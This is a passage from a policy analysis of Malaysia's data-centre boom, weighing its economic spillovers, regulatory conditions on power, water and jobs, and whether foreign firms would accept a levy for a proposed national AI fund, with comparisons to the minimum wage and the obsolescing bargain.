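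Gopalan is deputy secretary-general of the Socialist Party of Malaysia, which is critical of the boom, so he may have picked the least flattering findings. But they agree with AMRO's assessment, and Bank Negara has no obvious reason to understate the industry's benefits. Its governor expects today's equipment imports to strengthen exports later. That is consistent with the findings, since exports can grow quickly even if only a small part of the proceeds stays in Malaysia.

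The study also estimates that a 50-megawatt data centre can use as much electricity as about 22,000 households and as much water as about 2,200. The electricity figure looks too low, because a centre running at its full 50 megawatts would use about 1,660 kilowatt-hours a month for each of those households, several times what an ordinary Malaysian home needs. Bank Negara may have assumed that the centre runs well below full power. The water figure is more plausible, since on AMRO's estimate of water use it works out at about 950 litres per household per day, a reasonable amount for a family of four or five.

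### The government's case

Officials argue that the number of jobs inside data centres is a poor measure of their benefits. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, who chairs the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, said in June 2026 that the benefits are "more indirect" and come from the businesses that grow up around the centres, according to Bernama's *Data Centres Generate Wider Indirect Economic Spillover Benefits* (2026). In The Star's *Data centres generate wider indirect economic spillover benefits* (2026), he compared a data centre to a highway, which employs few people after it opens but can be very valuable to everyone who drives on it.

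The comparison with a highway works only if Malaysians use the data centres. Zaikariah notes that the centres mainly serve foreign customers and that countries without many data centres have built successful digital economies. A Malaysian start-up can rent computing power in Singapore. A data centre in Johor may give it a slightly faster connection, and some firms have to keep their data in the country, but most could manage without a local centre. Charles Santiago, a former member of parliament, also questioned how much of the indirect benefit Malaysia is capturing, in Malaysiakini's *How much value is M'sia capturing via data centres' spillover effect* (2026).

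The trade ministry's argument about skills is stronger. It told the upper house of Parliament that data centres give Malaysians expertise and high-value jobs, and that companies work with local universities on AI training, according to MIDA's *MITI*. An engineer who learns to run a large cooling system can take that skill to another employer or start a firm. This benefit may outlast the construction work, but it depends on how many people the companies train, and a workforce of 50 per centre will not spread these skills widely.

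The consultancy BCG gives the most optimistic numbers. It estimates that each dollar of data centre investment could generate $2.60 of economic output, for a total of RM195–260 billion between 2024 and 2030. It also expects the industry to create 130,000 to 190,000 permanent jobs by 2030.

The $2.60 of output could mean much less than $2.60 of income, because total output counts every sale along the supply chain. If a quarry sells RM1 million of limestone to a cement maker, which then sells RM3 million of cement to a builder, output rises by RM4 million, but the two businesses have added only RM3 million of value.

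BCG's jobs figure needs similar care. If all 187 operating and planned data centres had 50 permanent staff each, they would employ 9,350 people. With 150 each, they would employ about 28,000. At those staffing levels, most of the jobs BCG estimates would have to be outside the centres, and BCG counts construction jobs as "permanent". The estimate could be right if Malaysia keeps building for many years and suppliers open factories there.

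In September 2026, Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said the industry should move beyond attracting investment towards AI adoption, local innovation and better jobs. He probably would not have said this if he thought the indirect benefits were already arriving on their own.

### The critics' case

Gopalan replied that Johari should have asked these questions before approving hundreds of billions of ringgit of investment. His party wants the government to publish a balance sheet for the industry, with the cost of the tax breaks, cheap utilities, land and infrastructure on one side and the taxes, permanent jobs and local purchases on the other.

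This demand is sensible and would cost little to meet, because the tax authorities already have the companies' returns and could publish totals without revealing any one company's affairs. The totals would also help the ministries studying the AI fund. If the centres pay almost no tax because of incentives, the simplest way to collect more from AI may be to offer smaller incentives to the next applicants.

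A balance sheet could mislead in two ways. Tax breaks come early in a centre's life, so the public accounts may look bad for ten years and then improve. The balance sheet could also overstate the loss by counting the full RM960 million in the earlier example, which Malaysia lost only if the company would have come without the allowance. If the company would otherwise have gone to Indonesia or Thailand, Malaysia would have collected nothing from it.

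AMRO's account suggests that many companies had reasons to come besides the allowance. Malaysia has cheap electricity, plenty of water and few earthquakes, and Johor is next to Singapore, which had stopped approving large data centres. Indonesia and Thailand cannot match all of these advantages. The allowance may still have been decisive for some projects, and it may matter more now that Singapore accepts new centres again. Even so, the government probably gave some companies a large tax cut for projects they already planned.

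In *Is Malaysia an AI nation or just another AI landlord?* (2026), published by the reform group Aliran, Kua Kia Soong argues that countries advance by developing their own expertise, research and products, which renting out space for other people's machines does not require. *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom*, a study from the Singapore research institute ISEAS, similarly finds a gap between the government's ambition for Malaysia to become an "AI Nation" and its policies for getting there.

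Malaysia has some advantages as a landlord to foreign AI companies. AI chips lose their value quickly, and the foreign owner bears that loss. If demand for AI collapses, SoftBank or Google will lose far more than Malaysia will. A country can also do well from rent if it charges enough and invests the money, as Norway did with its oil. But Malaysia has been giving its best tenants a discount. An AI wealth fund would in effect raise the rent, without waiting for Malaysia to produce a company like OpenAI.

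An analyst quoted by Bernama thought data centres could raise productivity across the economy, but warned that their capacity might grow faster than Malaysia's share of the value.

### Does AI widen inequality in Malaysia?

Anwar said the spread of AI can deepen inequality. Data centres have little direct effect on pay, because they employ few people in a workforce of about 17 million. They probably widen the wealth gap a little, because landowners in Johor, building contractors and Tenaga's shareholders gain, while a family in Kelantan, a poorer state in the north-east, gets very little. A fund that paid every citizen would spread the gains more evenly than the boom does.

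The larger effect would come from employers using AI in offices, shops and factories, but the evidence on this is much weaker. TalentCorp, a government agency that works on skills, has studied how AI, digital technology and the green economy together will affect Malaysian jobs. Studies of this kind estimate how many jobs will change but do not measure whether the people in those jobs end up with lower pay. An accountant whose software does half the work may lose the job, or may take on twice as many clients and earn more.

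Omar (2024) called the effect of new technology on jobs and livelihoods a delicate challenge for policymakers in *Future of work in East Asia*, a speech he gave as deputy governor of Bank Negara. His worry was reasonable, but the speech does not show that AI has already made Malaysia more unequal. To test that, researchers would need to compare several years of pay in jobs that use AI heavily with pay in similar jobs that do not, and check how much of the extra profit went to owners. Until someone does, Anwar's premise is a plausible forecast.

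Even if he is right, a charge on data centres might not fall on the companies that replace workers with AI. A bank in Kuala Lumpur could replace its clerks with an AI model that runs in Virginia, and a levy on electricity in Johor would collect nothing from the bank. A data centre in Johor that serves customers in Tokyo would pay the levy even though it had not displaced any Malaysian workers. If Anwar wants the fund to compensate workers who lose their jobs, he may also need to tax the profits of the Malaysian companies that replace them.

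## What conditions does Malaysia already set for foreign AI and data-centre investors?

A company that wants to build a large data centre in Malaysia needs federal approval, planning permission for the site, and a supply of electricity and water. If it also wants a tax break, it has to promise to run the centre efficiently, hire Malaysians and use local suppliers. These conditions give the government considerable control over which centres open but much less over what happens inside them later, and none of them gives citizens money or shares.

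Anwar said Malaysia had imposed firm conditions when he discussed the AI fund on 25 November, Free Malaysia Today reported. News searches found no full list of these conditions. Three weeks earlier, he had said data centres faced strict environmental conditions, according to The Star's *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Anwar* (2026). He may not have been referring to the same conditions, so the rules are a better guide than his summary.

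| Condition | Who sets it | Legal form | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough spare power and water, and a benefit in AI or advanced technology | Federal task force and investment authority | Government approval | No approval |
| Energy and water efficiency | Trade ministry | Guidelines, tied to tax incentives | It cannot claim the incentives |
| Electricity price and connection | Federal government and Tenaga | Regulated tariff and a supply contract | Depends on the contract |
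| Cooling water | Water regulator and state water companies | Tariff and supply approval | Less water, or none |
| Local jobs, suppliers and training | Federal government | Condition of a tax incentive | It risks losing the incentive |
| Location and noise | Federal guidelines, applied by state and local authorities | Planning permission | No permission to build |

### Federal approval

The government set up the Data Centre Task Force in February 2025 to oversee planning, infrastructure and investment strategy for the industry. It is a committee of ministries and agencies rather than a regulator with its own Act. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) processes and approves each new centre or expansion, The Vibes reported.

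The trade ministry and the Digital Ministry chair it together. Its members include the energy, water and communications regulators, according to The Vibes. The two ministries studying the AI fund are the Digital Ministry and the ministry that oversees the communications regulator. Both therefore already have a way to find out what data centre companies have promised, which should save them time.

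Deputy Trade Minister Sim Tze Tzin told Parliament in July 2026 that the task force checks every application against the available power and water. He said residents come first and data centres can have only what is left over. He added that Malaysia still had enough spare capacity for the applications before the task force (Bernama, *Government To Approve Data Centre Projects*, 2026).

Companies also have to offer something beyond ordinary data storage. In February 2026, Anwar said the government had for nearly two years restricted new data centres unrelated to AI, to reduce pressure on the power grid and water supply (Bernama's *Non-AI Data Centres Restricted, Power and Water Supply Sufficient* (2026)). He also said the government would not allow in centres that could not offer additional benefits in AI or advanced technology (The Star's *Only data centres that benefit Malaysia allowed to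 set up shop* (2026)).

The restriction makes more sense as a way to keep limited electricity for the centres the government values most than as a way to save it, because AI centres use much more electricity in the same space. An ordinary rack, or cabinet of computers, draws 5 to 10 kilowatts and an AI rack draws 60 or more, according to Zaikariah and Loo's *AI and climate considerations*, a policy paper from the think tank ISIS Malaysia.

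It is also hard to enforce. Zaikariah and Loo conclude that the government cannot do so in practice, because neither officials nor operators know what a centre's customers are running. An inspector can check that a building has the dense racks and liquid cooling that AI needs, but the chips inside can also render an animated film, and the operator renting them out may never learn what they are used for. The paper recommends that operators disclose what kind of work their centres do and that the government verify the disclosures.

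Even a data centre that runs only AI may do little for Malaysia. A company could fill a centre in Johor with AI chips and satisfy the government's test while using every chip to run a chatbot for customers overseas. The national AI roadmap for 2021–25 gave priority to agriculture, health care, smart cities, education and public services, and much of that work needs little computing. Zaikariah and Loo give the example of a model of the Klang River that explains more than 98% of the variation in water levels and helps forecasters give earlier flood warnings.

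Operators must also comply with American rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

### Efficiency targets

Malaysia uses three ratios to judge how efficiently a data centre runs. One of them, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is all the electricity the centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use. If the computers draw 100 megawatts and cooling, lighting and other equipment draw another 40, the PUE is 140 divided by 100, or 1.4. A centre that used electricity only for computing would score 1.0, so lower is better.

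If the operator installed better cooling and cut the 40 megawatts to 20, the PUE would fall to 1.2. The centre would save about 175 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth RM70 million at an assumed price of 40 sen each. Operators therefore have a good reason to improve their PUE even without a government target.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. AMRO estimates that 100 megawatts of capacity needs about 4.2 million litres a day. Computers drawing 100 megawatts all day use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours, which gives a WUE of 1.75.

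An operator can often improve one of these ratios by making the other worse. For example, cooling a building by evaporating water saves electricity but uses more water. Malaysia therefore needs both targets, and the water target matters more because water is usually cheap, which gives operators less reason to save it.

The third ratio, carbon usage effectiveness, compares a centre's carbon emissions with the electricity its computers use. It depends heavily on the power grid, which BMI expects to keep getting more than 75% of its power from fossil fuels until at least 2033. A company can buy certificates from a solar farm and report lower emissions while its building still runs mostly on gas and coal power. Zaikariah and Loo want a standard way to count these certificates, so that two companies cannot report different emissions for the same electricity.

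The trade ministry's sustainability guidelines, issued in December 2024, cover all three ratios. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes the guidelines as a mixture of best practices and regulatory standards. They bind companies mainly through the tax system. Two months before their release, the trade minister said that companies applying for incentives would have to meet them, according to The Star's *Miti finalising sustainable development guidelines for data centres* (2024).

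Malaysia's Green Building Index, which rates how environmentally friendly buildings are, has a rating tool for data centres. The tool was due to apply to all registered projects from 1 February 2026, and a company may include its certificate when it applies to MIDA, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). An outside rating means officials don't have to rely entirely on the company's own figures.

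### What happens if a centre misses its targets

Data-centre operators cannot claim investment incentives if they do not meet the energy and water commitments they made to the government, according to an answer given to Parliament and reported in The Star's *Data centres must meet efficiency commitments or lose out on incentives* (7 December 2026).

This could cost the RM10 billion centre in the earlier example an allowance worth up to RM960 million in tax over ten years. If its owner already had to pay a top-up tax that brought its rate to 15%, the loss would be the difference between 15% and 24%, or about RM360 million. Either sum would be enough to pay for better cooling.

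But a company that never received an incentive has nothing to lose. Malaysia approved 143 data centre projects between 2021 and June 2025, and only 25 of them had incentives under the main scheme. The other 118 may have had other tax breaks, and the 25 may include many of the largest centres. Even so, the penalty would probably have more effect if it applied to a centre's approval or its electricity supply. (The 143 projects together were worth RM144.4 billion. The 25 were therefore worth less than that, and the investment for each of their 1,429 expected jobs was below RM101 million.)

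The penalty also depends on reliable measurements. Most companies in Malaysia do not publish how much energy and water they use, and outsiders cannot always verify the figures they do publish, according to Zaikariah and Loo. Officials may have better data than the public. If they published each centre's targets and results once a year, residents could see whether an operator had kept its promises and, if not, whether the government had withheld anything from it.

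### Electricity and the grid

Data centres pay a regulated electricity tariff and sign supply agreements with Tenaga. By December 2024, 38 projects had signed agreements for a combined maximum of 5,900 megawatts. This is more than five times what data centres were using in April 2026.

Since September 2024, companies have also been able to buy renewable power directly from its producers. A data centre might sign a contract with a solar farm in another state and pay a charge to receive the electricity through the national grid. The government told Parliament in February 2025 that these charges would help pay to strengthen the grid, and that this was crucial "to reduce the tariff increase for electricity users", according to The Star's *Government commits to renewable energy growth as data centres multiply in Malaysia* (2025).

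That wording is less reassuring than the government's later promise that developers would pay the full cost of upgrades, because it covers only reducing an increase, not preventing one. Both statements can be true if other charges cover the rest, but a household can't tell from its bill whether they do.

Data-centre companies also reserve far more electricity than they use. Choy (2025) reported that in November 2025 data centres were using less than half of the maximum demand they had declared, and that the government wanted them to reach 85%. The Energy Commission thought some applications were likely to be speculative. A developer might ask for 200 megawatts before it has any customers, because a site with a guaranteed supply is easier to sell.

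The centres could reach 85% use without drawing more electricity than they did in April 2026 if they gave back about 740 of their roughly 2,040 approved megawatts. Some capacity is unused because a new centre takes time to fill with computers. But a company has little reason to give up spare capacity unless keeping it costs money. A charge on unused capacity would provide that reason, and it would fall on speculators rather than on companies that use what they asked for.

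Operators are more optimistic about demand. Cheam Tat Inn, who runs the Malaysian business of the American data centre company Equinix, said Malaysia did not have too many centres. He accepted that power and water were constrained, largely because of the surge in building, but said the task force was addressing this, according to The Star's *M’sia has room for more DCs despite rapid growth* (2026). Stricter approvals also limit new competitors, which gives established operators such as Equinix a reason to support the task force.

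### Water

Officially, residents have first claim on water. EdgeProp reported that data centres' supply was only 21% to 28% of their initial requests. This could mean that water officials are strict, or that companies ask for several times what they need.

Data centres use little water for now. Those in Johor used 9.07 million litres a day in late 2025, or 0.6% of the state's total, according to The Vibes. Those in Selangor, Kuala Lumpur and Putrajaya together used 0.47 million litres a day, or 0.012% of the total there. Liew Chin Tong, then deputy trade minister, gave Parliament these figures in reply to concerns about the industry's use of resources.

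The water-use figures suggest that data centres are not yet draining Johor's reservoirs, but most of the planned centres had not been built when those figures were collected. AMRO estimates that 3,000 megawatts of data-centre capacity running at full power would need 126 million litres of water a day. That is about 8% of all the water Johor uses now. Better cooling could reduce the amount considerably, which is one reason the WUE targets matter.

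A statewide average can also hide a local shortage. If ten data centres draw on the same treatment plant, the families it serves may have low water pressure in a dry month even though the state has plenty of water. Zaikariah and Loo think Malaysia's water governance system can't yet manage both household and new industrial demand.

The government could make its promise to residents more convincing by saying what happens in a drought. Refusing water to an unbuilt data centre is much easier than cutting off the supply to one that cost RM10 billion and has customers who expect it to run all day.

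### Jobs, suppliers and training

Companies accept most of their local obligations in return for a tax break. Under the main incentive scheme, a new company can get an allowance of 60% or 100% of its capital spending. According to AMRO, the rate depends on how much the company invests, how many full-time Malaysians it employs, what it does to develop local suppliers, and its use of green and advanced technology.

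The scheme's conditions get stricter over time. In the first five years, a company must appoint at least one local supplier and work with universities and technical institutions. To keep the incentive for another five years, it must show a substantial increase in results such as high-value jobs and local spending, and run at least three programmes to develop local suppliers, according to the accounting firm Deloitte. Phasing in the conditions is sensible, because a new centre cannot do everything at once and a company might otherwise neglect its promises once it had the tax break.

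Some of the requirements look easy to meet. A company could appoint a local supplier to provide security guards, which would do little to help Malaysian engineers learn to build cooling systems. The government can set tougher terms in a company's approval letter, but the public can't tell whether it does without seeing those letters.

The higher allowance may also be a weak incentive. The RM10 billion centre in the earlier example would have a taxable income of RM4 billion over ten years. If the company could use the allowance against its whole income, a 60% allowance, worth RM6 billion, would already reduce its taxable income to zero. The company would then gain nothing from meeting the stricter conditions for 100%, although a more profitable centre could.

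In June 2026, the newspaper Utusan Malaysia reported that the country had a more ambitious aim, to ensure that every AI investment brought economic benefits from its first day (Ahmad Tarmizi, 2026, *Malaysia perketat penilaian pelaburan AI*, "Malaysia tightens assessment of AI investments"). A centre with a full tax allowance would have to provide those first-day benefits through wages, rent, utility bills and purchases.

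Training is probably the condition most likely to help Malaysians after a data centre closes, because workers keep their skills. The Johor Talent Development Council has a programme for data centre technicians, and Amazon's cloud business works with a Malaysian government agency on another.

The government has begun to reduce one tax break. Since 1 January 2026, data centre companies with Malaysia Digital status, which gives technology firms access to various privileges, have needed the Finance Ministry's approval for each exemption from import duty and sales tax. An exemption can last up to five years and cover up to three companies in the same group, according to the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, the agency that runs the programme (MDEC (2026)).

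This could matter a lot for an industry that imports most of its equipment. On RM6 billion of servers and chips, each percentage point of tax comes to RM60 million. A company that replaced its computers after six years might have to pay tax on the new ones, even if the first set was exempt.

### Johor and the other states

A foreign company also needs the state government's support, because Malaysian states control land and can refuse a site even when federal officials want the investment. Federal planning guidelines from November 2024 cover most data centres above one megawatt. They limit construction to commercial and industrial areas and require a buffer zone near homes to reduce noise.

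The clearest evidence that Malaysia turns companies away comes from Johor, which has its own committee to coordinate data centre development. According to AMRO, around 30% of applications submitted there between June and October 2024 were rejected, mostly because the companies did not show that they would use resources sustainably.

BMI put Malaysia's overall rejection rate at nearly 30%, in The Star's *Malaysia prioritising high-value Ai data centre, says BMI* (2026). BMI may have been repeating the Johor figure, since the two are so close. Neither figure measures the quality of the rejected proposals. If many came from speculators with no customers, Malaysia could refuse 30% of applications and lose very little real investment.

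BMI expects Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines to compete for the data centres that Malaysia no longer wants, mainly those that do not run AI. If BMI is right, Malaysia's conditions will lose it some investment, but mostly in the part of the industry it was already trying to limit.

Many people in Johor think the conditions are still too weak. In 2026, residents protested over a data centre complex at the southern tip of the state. These were the first protests of their kind in the country, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) reported that developers and officials have since paid more attention to sustainability.

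Gobind, the digital minister, has accepted that public concerns about energy and water are legitimate and must be addressed (The Star's *Data centre energy, water concerns must be addressed, says Gobind* (2026)). Sim's promise to put residents first is a reasonable reply to concerns about water, but it does less for a family living beside a construction site. The buffer zones should help people near future centres, but probably not those near centres approved before November 2024.

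Researchers disagree about how well the whole system works. AMRO considers it more systematic than the rules in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. In their ISIS paper, Zaikariah and Loo found that approvals sometimes depart from the process set out in policy documents, and that the government designed its rules for a smaller industry. Both could be right, since AMRO mainly compared written rules, while Zaikariah and Loo also drew on 15 interviews with officials, companies and others in four countries. They could not confirm some of what interviewees told them, so their criticisms of actual practice are less certain than their account of the rules.

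### Whether any condition pays citizens

Malaysia bargains with foreign investors. Anwar said on 1 December that Google decided to invest US$15 billion (about RM61 billion) after nearly two years of discussions. A reliable electricity supply was one of the company's main considerations, according to AsiaOne's *Anwar* (2026). A company that depends on Malaysian electricity for decades has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

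So far, Malaysia has used its bargaining power to influence how companies build and run their data centres, but it has not asked for a payment to citizens or a stake in the business. Electricity and water charges cover the supply of those utilities. If a company loses its tax incentive, the extra tax it pays goes into the general budget, where Parliament can spend it on anything. Workers and suppliers also receive money, but only in return for their work, goods or services.

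A fund contribution would be a new kind of condition, and the obvious place for it is the approval letter a company receives under the incentive scheme. According to Deloitte, these letters can already include conditions on education, social goals and support for small businesses. Whether the government could also use them to demand cash for a national fund is a legal question, and the condition would apply only to companies that wanted the incentive.

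The amounts would also be modest. Suppose the government let the RM10 billion centre keep its full allowance only if it paid RM30 million a year into the fund. Without a top-up tax, the company would still save RM66 million a year, so it would probably agree. If 25 centres made the same deal, the fund would receive RM750 million a year, or about RM22 for each Malaysian.

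## Would foreign firms accept a charge as they accepted the minimum wage?

Many foreign firms would probably accept a modest charge if they knew the rate before they built, but the minimum wage is weak evidence for this because it costs a data centre almost nothing. Malaysia's bargaining power depends more on how much a company has already spent in the country and how easily it could build elsewhere.

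Anwar told viewers on 25 November that multinational companies had at first objected to paying a minimum wage. Free Malaysia Today reported that he conceded cheap labour might have attracted them three decades ago. He seems to be arguing that the companies complained but then paid and stayed, and that they would do the same if Malaysia asked for a share of the gains from AI. He did not name any of the companies in the reported remarks.

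### The minimum wage since 2013

Under the National Wages Consultative Council Act 2011, a council advises on Malaysia's national minimum wage and the government sets it by order. The table's rates up to 2025 come from Ministry of Finance Malaysia's *Economic Management and Prospects* (2025), and the 2027 rate comes from Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils 2027 national budget to ease living costs, boost tech* (2026).

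| Start | Monthly minimum | Who had to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | RM900 in Peninsular Malaysia, RM800 in Sabah, Sarawak and Labuan | Employers with six or more workers, and the rest from July 2013 |
| July 2016 | RM1,000 and RM920 in the same areas | All employers |
| January 2019 | RM1,100 | All employers |
| February 2020 | RM1,200 in urban areas, RM1,100 in rural areas | All employers |
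| May 2022 | RM1,500 | Employers with five or more workers, and the rest from July 2023 |
| February 2025 | RM1,700 | Employers with five or more workers, and the rest from August 2025 |
| June 2027 (planned) | RM2,000 | All except micro, small and medium-sized firms with annual sales below RM50 million |

The next increase, of 17.6%, will benefit more than four million workers, according to Utusan Malaysia's *Lebih 4 juta pekerja nikmati gaji minimum RM2,000 bermula Jun 2027* (2026). Manufacturers welcomed the exemption for smaller firms but wanted to know how long it would last and whom it covered, according to The Star's *FMM lauds halt on minimum wage hike for MSMEs* (2026). Most multinationals are probably too large to qualify.

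Employers do seem to have got used to the minimum wage, as Anwar suggests. The president of the Malaysian Employers Federation said the RM2,000 rate reflected the government's commitment to better incomes and living standards, according to The Star's *MEF backs minimum wage hike* (2026). But a week later, employers opposed a compulsory starting salary of RM2,500 for graduates and semi-skilled workers, saying it could raise costs and affect hiring (The Star's *Bosses* (2026)). Like that starting salary, a contribution to an AI fund would be a new rule rather than a higher rate under a familiar one.

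The government also prepared the RM2,000 rate carefully. The wage council began its studies and started meeting employers, workers and academics early in 2026, according to Astro Awani's *Gaji minimum RM2,000 ambil kira kepentingan majikan, pekerja*, and Anwar announced the rate in October. The consultation took more than half a year, even though employers had known the minimum wage since 2013. Companies would have many more questions about a fund.

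### What the minimum wage did to jobs and investment

The available studies do not show large job losses. Malaysia's Ministry of Finance estimated that the RM1,700 rate would raise unemployment by 0.03 percentage points in 2025–26, or roughly 5,000 people in a workforce of about 17 million. The ministry, which Anwar heads, was judging the government's own policy using internal calculations. But it also admitted that the minimum wage had done little to increase automation or reduce dependence on low-skilled foreign workers, two of the policy's original aims. That makes its favourable findings somewhat more believable.

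The academic evidence is less certain. In *Minimum Wage and Employment of Malaysian Low-skilled Workers*, Kek and Lai modelled employment using its past levels and current and past minimum wages. They found that low-skilled employment rose with the minimum wage in both the short and the long term. When they let the effect vary with other factors, the estimated effect became negative and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

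The minimum wage covers the whole country, so researchers have no similar group of Malaysian workers without one to compare. In a growing economy, jobs and the minimum wage can both rise without one causing the other. A column on the website of the Department of Statistics Malaysia cites research that found no significant fall in the demand for labour after the 2016 increase.

The effect was small partly because the minimum wage did not rise much faster than ordinary pay. It went from about 60% of the median wage to about 65% in the decade to 2023, according to the Finance Ministry. Labour is also a small part of most firms' costs, at 11.3% in 2022. If every worker in an average firm got a 17.6% raise, the firm's total costs would rise by about 2%. The real increase will be smaller because most workers already earn more than the minimum, and few multinationals would close a working factory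 over it.

Searches found no study of how the minimum wage affected foreign investment in Malaysia, which would be the most important evidence for judging Anwar's argument. Researchers could compare investment before and after 2013 in industries with many low-paid workers, such as clothing, and in industries with few. Employment figures can't show whether the minimum wage deterred foreign investment, because they leave out companies that chose another country, such as Vietnam, over Malaysia. Anwar's example has the same weakness, since he is describing companies that stayed.

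The Finance Ministry calculated from official statistics that 23.4% of business establishments paid less than the minimum wage. The average in the wage council's surveys was only about 9%, perhaps because employers are reluctant to admit breaking the law. Smaller firms made up 91.3% of the offenders, but they are also the great majority of all businesses, so this does not show that large firms are more likely to comply. A charge on data centres should be easier to enforce, because Malaysia has only 187 of them, including those still being planned.

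### How far the comparison holds

Anwar is right that Malaysia can set terms for every company operating in the country. A foreign manufacturer has to pay the minimum wage even if its head office dislikes it. The government also requires foreign technology companies to train local workers as a condition of investing, according to Bernama's *Foreign Tech Companies Must Provide Training For Local Talent*.

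But the minimum wage hardly affects data centres. The increase to RM2,000 would cost a factory with 5,000 workers on the current minimum RM18 million a year. A data centre with 50 such workers would pay RM180,000. In practice it would probably pay nothing, because a company with the full tax incentives must already pay its local staff at least RM5,000 a month. A fund contribution of RM30 million a year, as in the earlier example, would be more than 160 times as much as RM180,000, so a company that accepted the wage increase might still oppose the contribution.

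An employer also gets work in return for wages, and better-paid workers may stay longer. A company that pays into a fund gets nothing back unless the government offers something in return, such as faster approvals or a guaranteed power supply.

The minimum wage applies to both Malaysian and foreign employers, so a foreign factory's local competitors have to pay it too. A charge only on foreign AI companies would put them at a disadvantage against Malaysian ones and could conflict with Malaysia's trade and investment agreements. A charge on every large data centre, whoever owned it, would be more like the minimum wage.

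The law requires employers to pay the minimum wage, but Anwar has also tried to raise pay by persuasion. In September 2024, he praised the state investment fund Khazanah for paying its employees at least RM3,000 a month and hoped private companies would do the same, Bernama reported. Within a year of the government starting a reform programme for state-linked companies, 34 of these companies and investment funds had committed to pay 153,000 employees at least RM3,100, according to the Ministry of Finance Malaysia.

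Those commitments came from organisations with close ties to the state. Private employers were still resisting a compulsory RM2,500 wage for graduates two years after Anwar's appeal. The government doesn't own Google, so if Anwar is "engaging" with it before there is a law, he will need to offer it something or convince it that a law is coming.

### The obsolescing bargain

A government can often demand more from a foreign company after the company has invested. Raymond Vernon, an American economist, called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A company that has not started digging a copper mine can take its money to another country, so a government that wants the mine has to offer good terms. Once the mine is open, the company can't move it. Everyone also knows by then that the copper is there, so the original terms look too generous, and the government raises the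 company's taxes.

The same thing can happen with a data centre. Suppose a company plans to spend RM10 billion on one, with RM4 billion for the building, cooling and power connections and RM6 billion for servers and chips. It expects to earn RM400 million a year in Johor, or RM350 million in Thailand. While the company is still choosing where to build, Malaysia can set a charge of up to RM50 million a year. With any higher charge, the company would earn more in Thailand.

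After it has built in Johor, the company could still move its servers to Thailand, but not the building. If interest and wear on the RM4 billion building come to 8%, or RM320 million, a year, the company would earn RM350 million in Thailand and lose RM320 million on the empty building, leaving it with RM30 million. It would therefore be better off staying in Johor unless Malaysia charged more than RM370 million a year. Before it built, that limit was RM50 million.

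This example assumes that nobody would buy the building. If another operator would, the company would lose less by leaving. But the buyer would also have to pay the charge and would therefore offer less, so the company could not escape the cost entirely.

Data centres also differ from mines because their most expensive equipment does not last long. An owner may need to replace the chips after five or six years, and can then put the new ones in another country. A large cloud company can also move work between its data centres without moving any equipment. If Malaysia set a high charge on electricity, the company could run some of its AI models in Jakarta and leave part of a Johor data centre idle.

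### Finished and planned data centres

Malaysia therefore has the most leverage over companies with finished data centres, but most of the industry it hopes for does not exist yet. In April 2026, data centres were using less than a tenth of the electricity that projects had been approved to use by August. Some developers of unbuilt centres have bought land or paid deposits, which they would lose by leaving. Many others can still cancel at little cost.

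The government could charge only the finished centres, since their owners are the least likely to leave. This would raise money quickly, but companies that had not built yet would expect the same treatment later. Suppose the fund collected RM30 million a year from each of 25 centres, or RM750 million a year in total. If the charge led SoftBank to cut its possible US$50 billion investment by a tenth, Malaysia would lose about RM20 billion of spending. At AMRO's estimated local share of 30%, people and companies in Malaysia would lose about RM6 billion of income. The fund would take eight years to collect that much. However, the RM6 billion would have gone mainly to landowners, builders and their workers, while the fund could pay every citizen.

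Charging only new centres would be fairer to companies that invested under the old terms. But it would put the whole charge on the companies that can most easily go elsewhere, and the fund would collect very little for several years.

The best compromise is probably a low charge on all large centres, with any increases announced years ahead so that companies can plan for the cost. The government did something similar with the minimum wage when it gave the smallest employers extra time to pay the new rates in 2013, 2022 and 2025. Companies may still doubt that a future government would keep to the schedule, because they understand the obsolescing bargain too. The larger ones will ask for guarantees before they build.

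### Competition from Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore

How much Malaysia can charge also depends on what its neighbours offer. Singapore has the customers and the internet connections but very little land, so it could take only a small part of Johor's business. Batam, an Indonesian island about 20 kilometres from Singapore, is a better substitute for Johor. Thailand has more room for large sites but is farther from Singapore's customers. BMI expects the Philippines to compete too, at least for the non-AI data centres that Malaysia turns away.

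A Singapore bank that needs its payment system to respond within milliseconds will want a data centre nearby, but a company training an AI model can do it almost anywhere with cheap electricity and enough chips. A high charge might therefore drive away AI training first, even though the government prefers AI centres to ordinary ones.

Malaysia's cheap electricity gives it an advantage it could charge for. If a company saves RM100 million a year by putting a data centre in Johor rather than in its next-best location, a charge of RM30 million a year should not change its decision. The government would need a rough estimate of this saving before setting a rate, but companies know their own figures and have an incentive to understate them.

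The government is still competing for foreign investors with tax breaks. The 2027 budget extends an allowance of up to 100% for green investment until the end of 2030. It also offers new companies a 5% tax rate on income from global services hubs, Xinhua reported. A company that qualified for either break could save more in tax than it paid into a fund.

Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia could agree to charge data centres the same rate, so that a company could not reduce the charge by moving between them. Anwar could propose this through Asean. The agreement would be hard to maintain, because each government could attract more investment by quietly offering a discount, and companies could still go to India.

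### The American rule on chips

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that will require an American licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Data centres will also need a licence to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other places. The rule takes effect once it appears in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal (The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026)).

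Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore face the same licence requirement as Malaysia, so the rule gives them no advantage over it. The Philippines is not among the five countries, which may help it a little. The Star reported that projects which depend on Chinese customers were particularly exposed to the rule. If those customers leave, Malaysia will rely more on American companies, which can then bargain harder over any charge.

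The rule also reduces Malaysia's power over finished data centres, because US licensing decisions now affect how long a centre in Johor stays profitable. An owner that can't get a licence for new chips will eventually be left with outdated ones, and a government can't collect much from a centre that earns very little.

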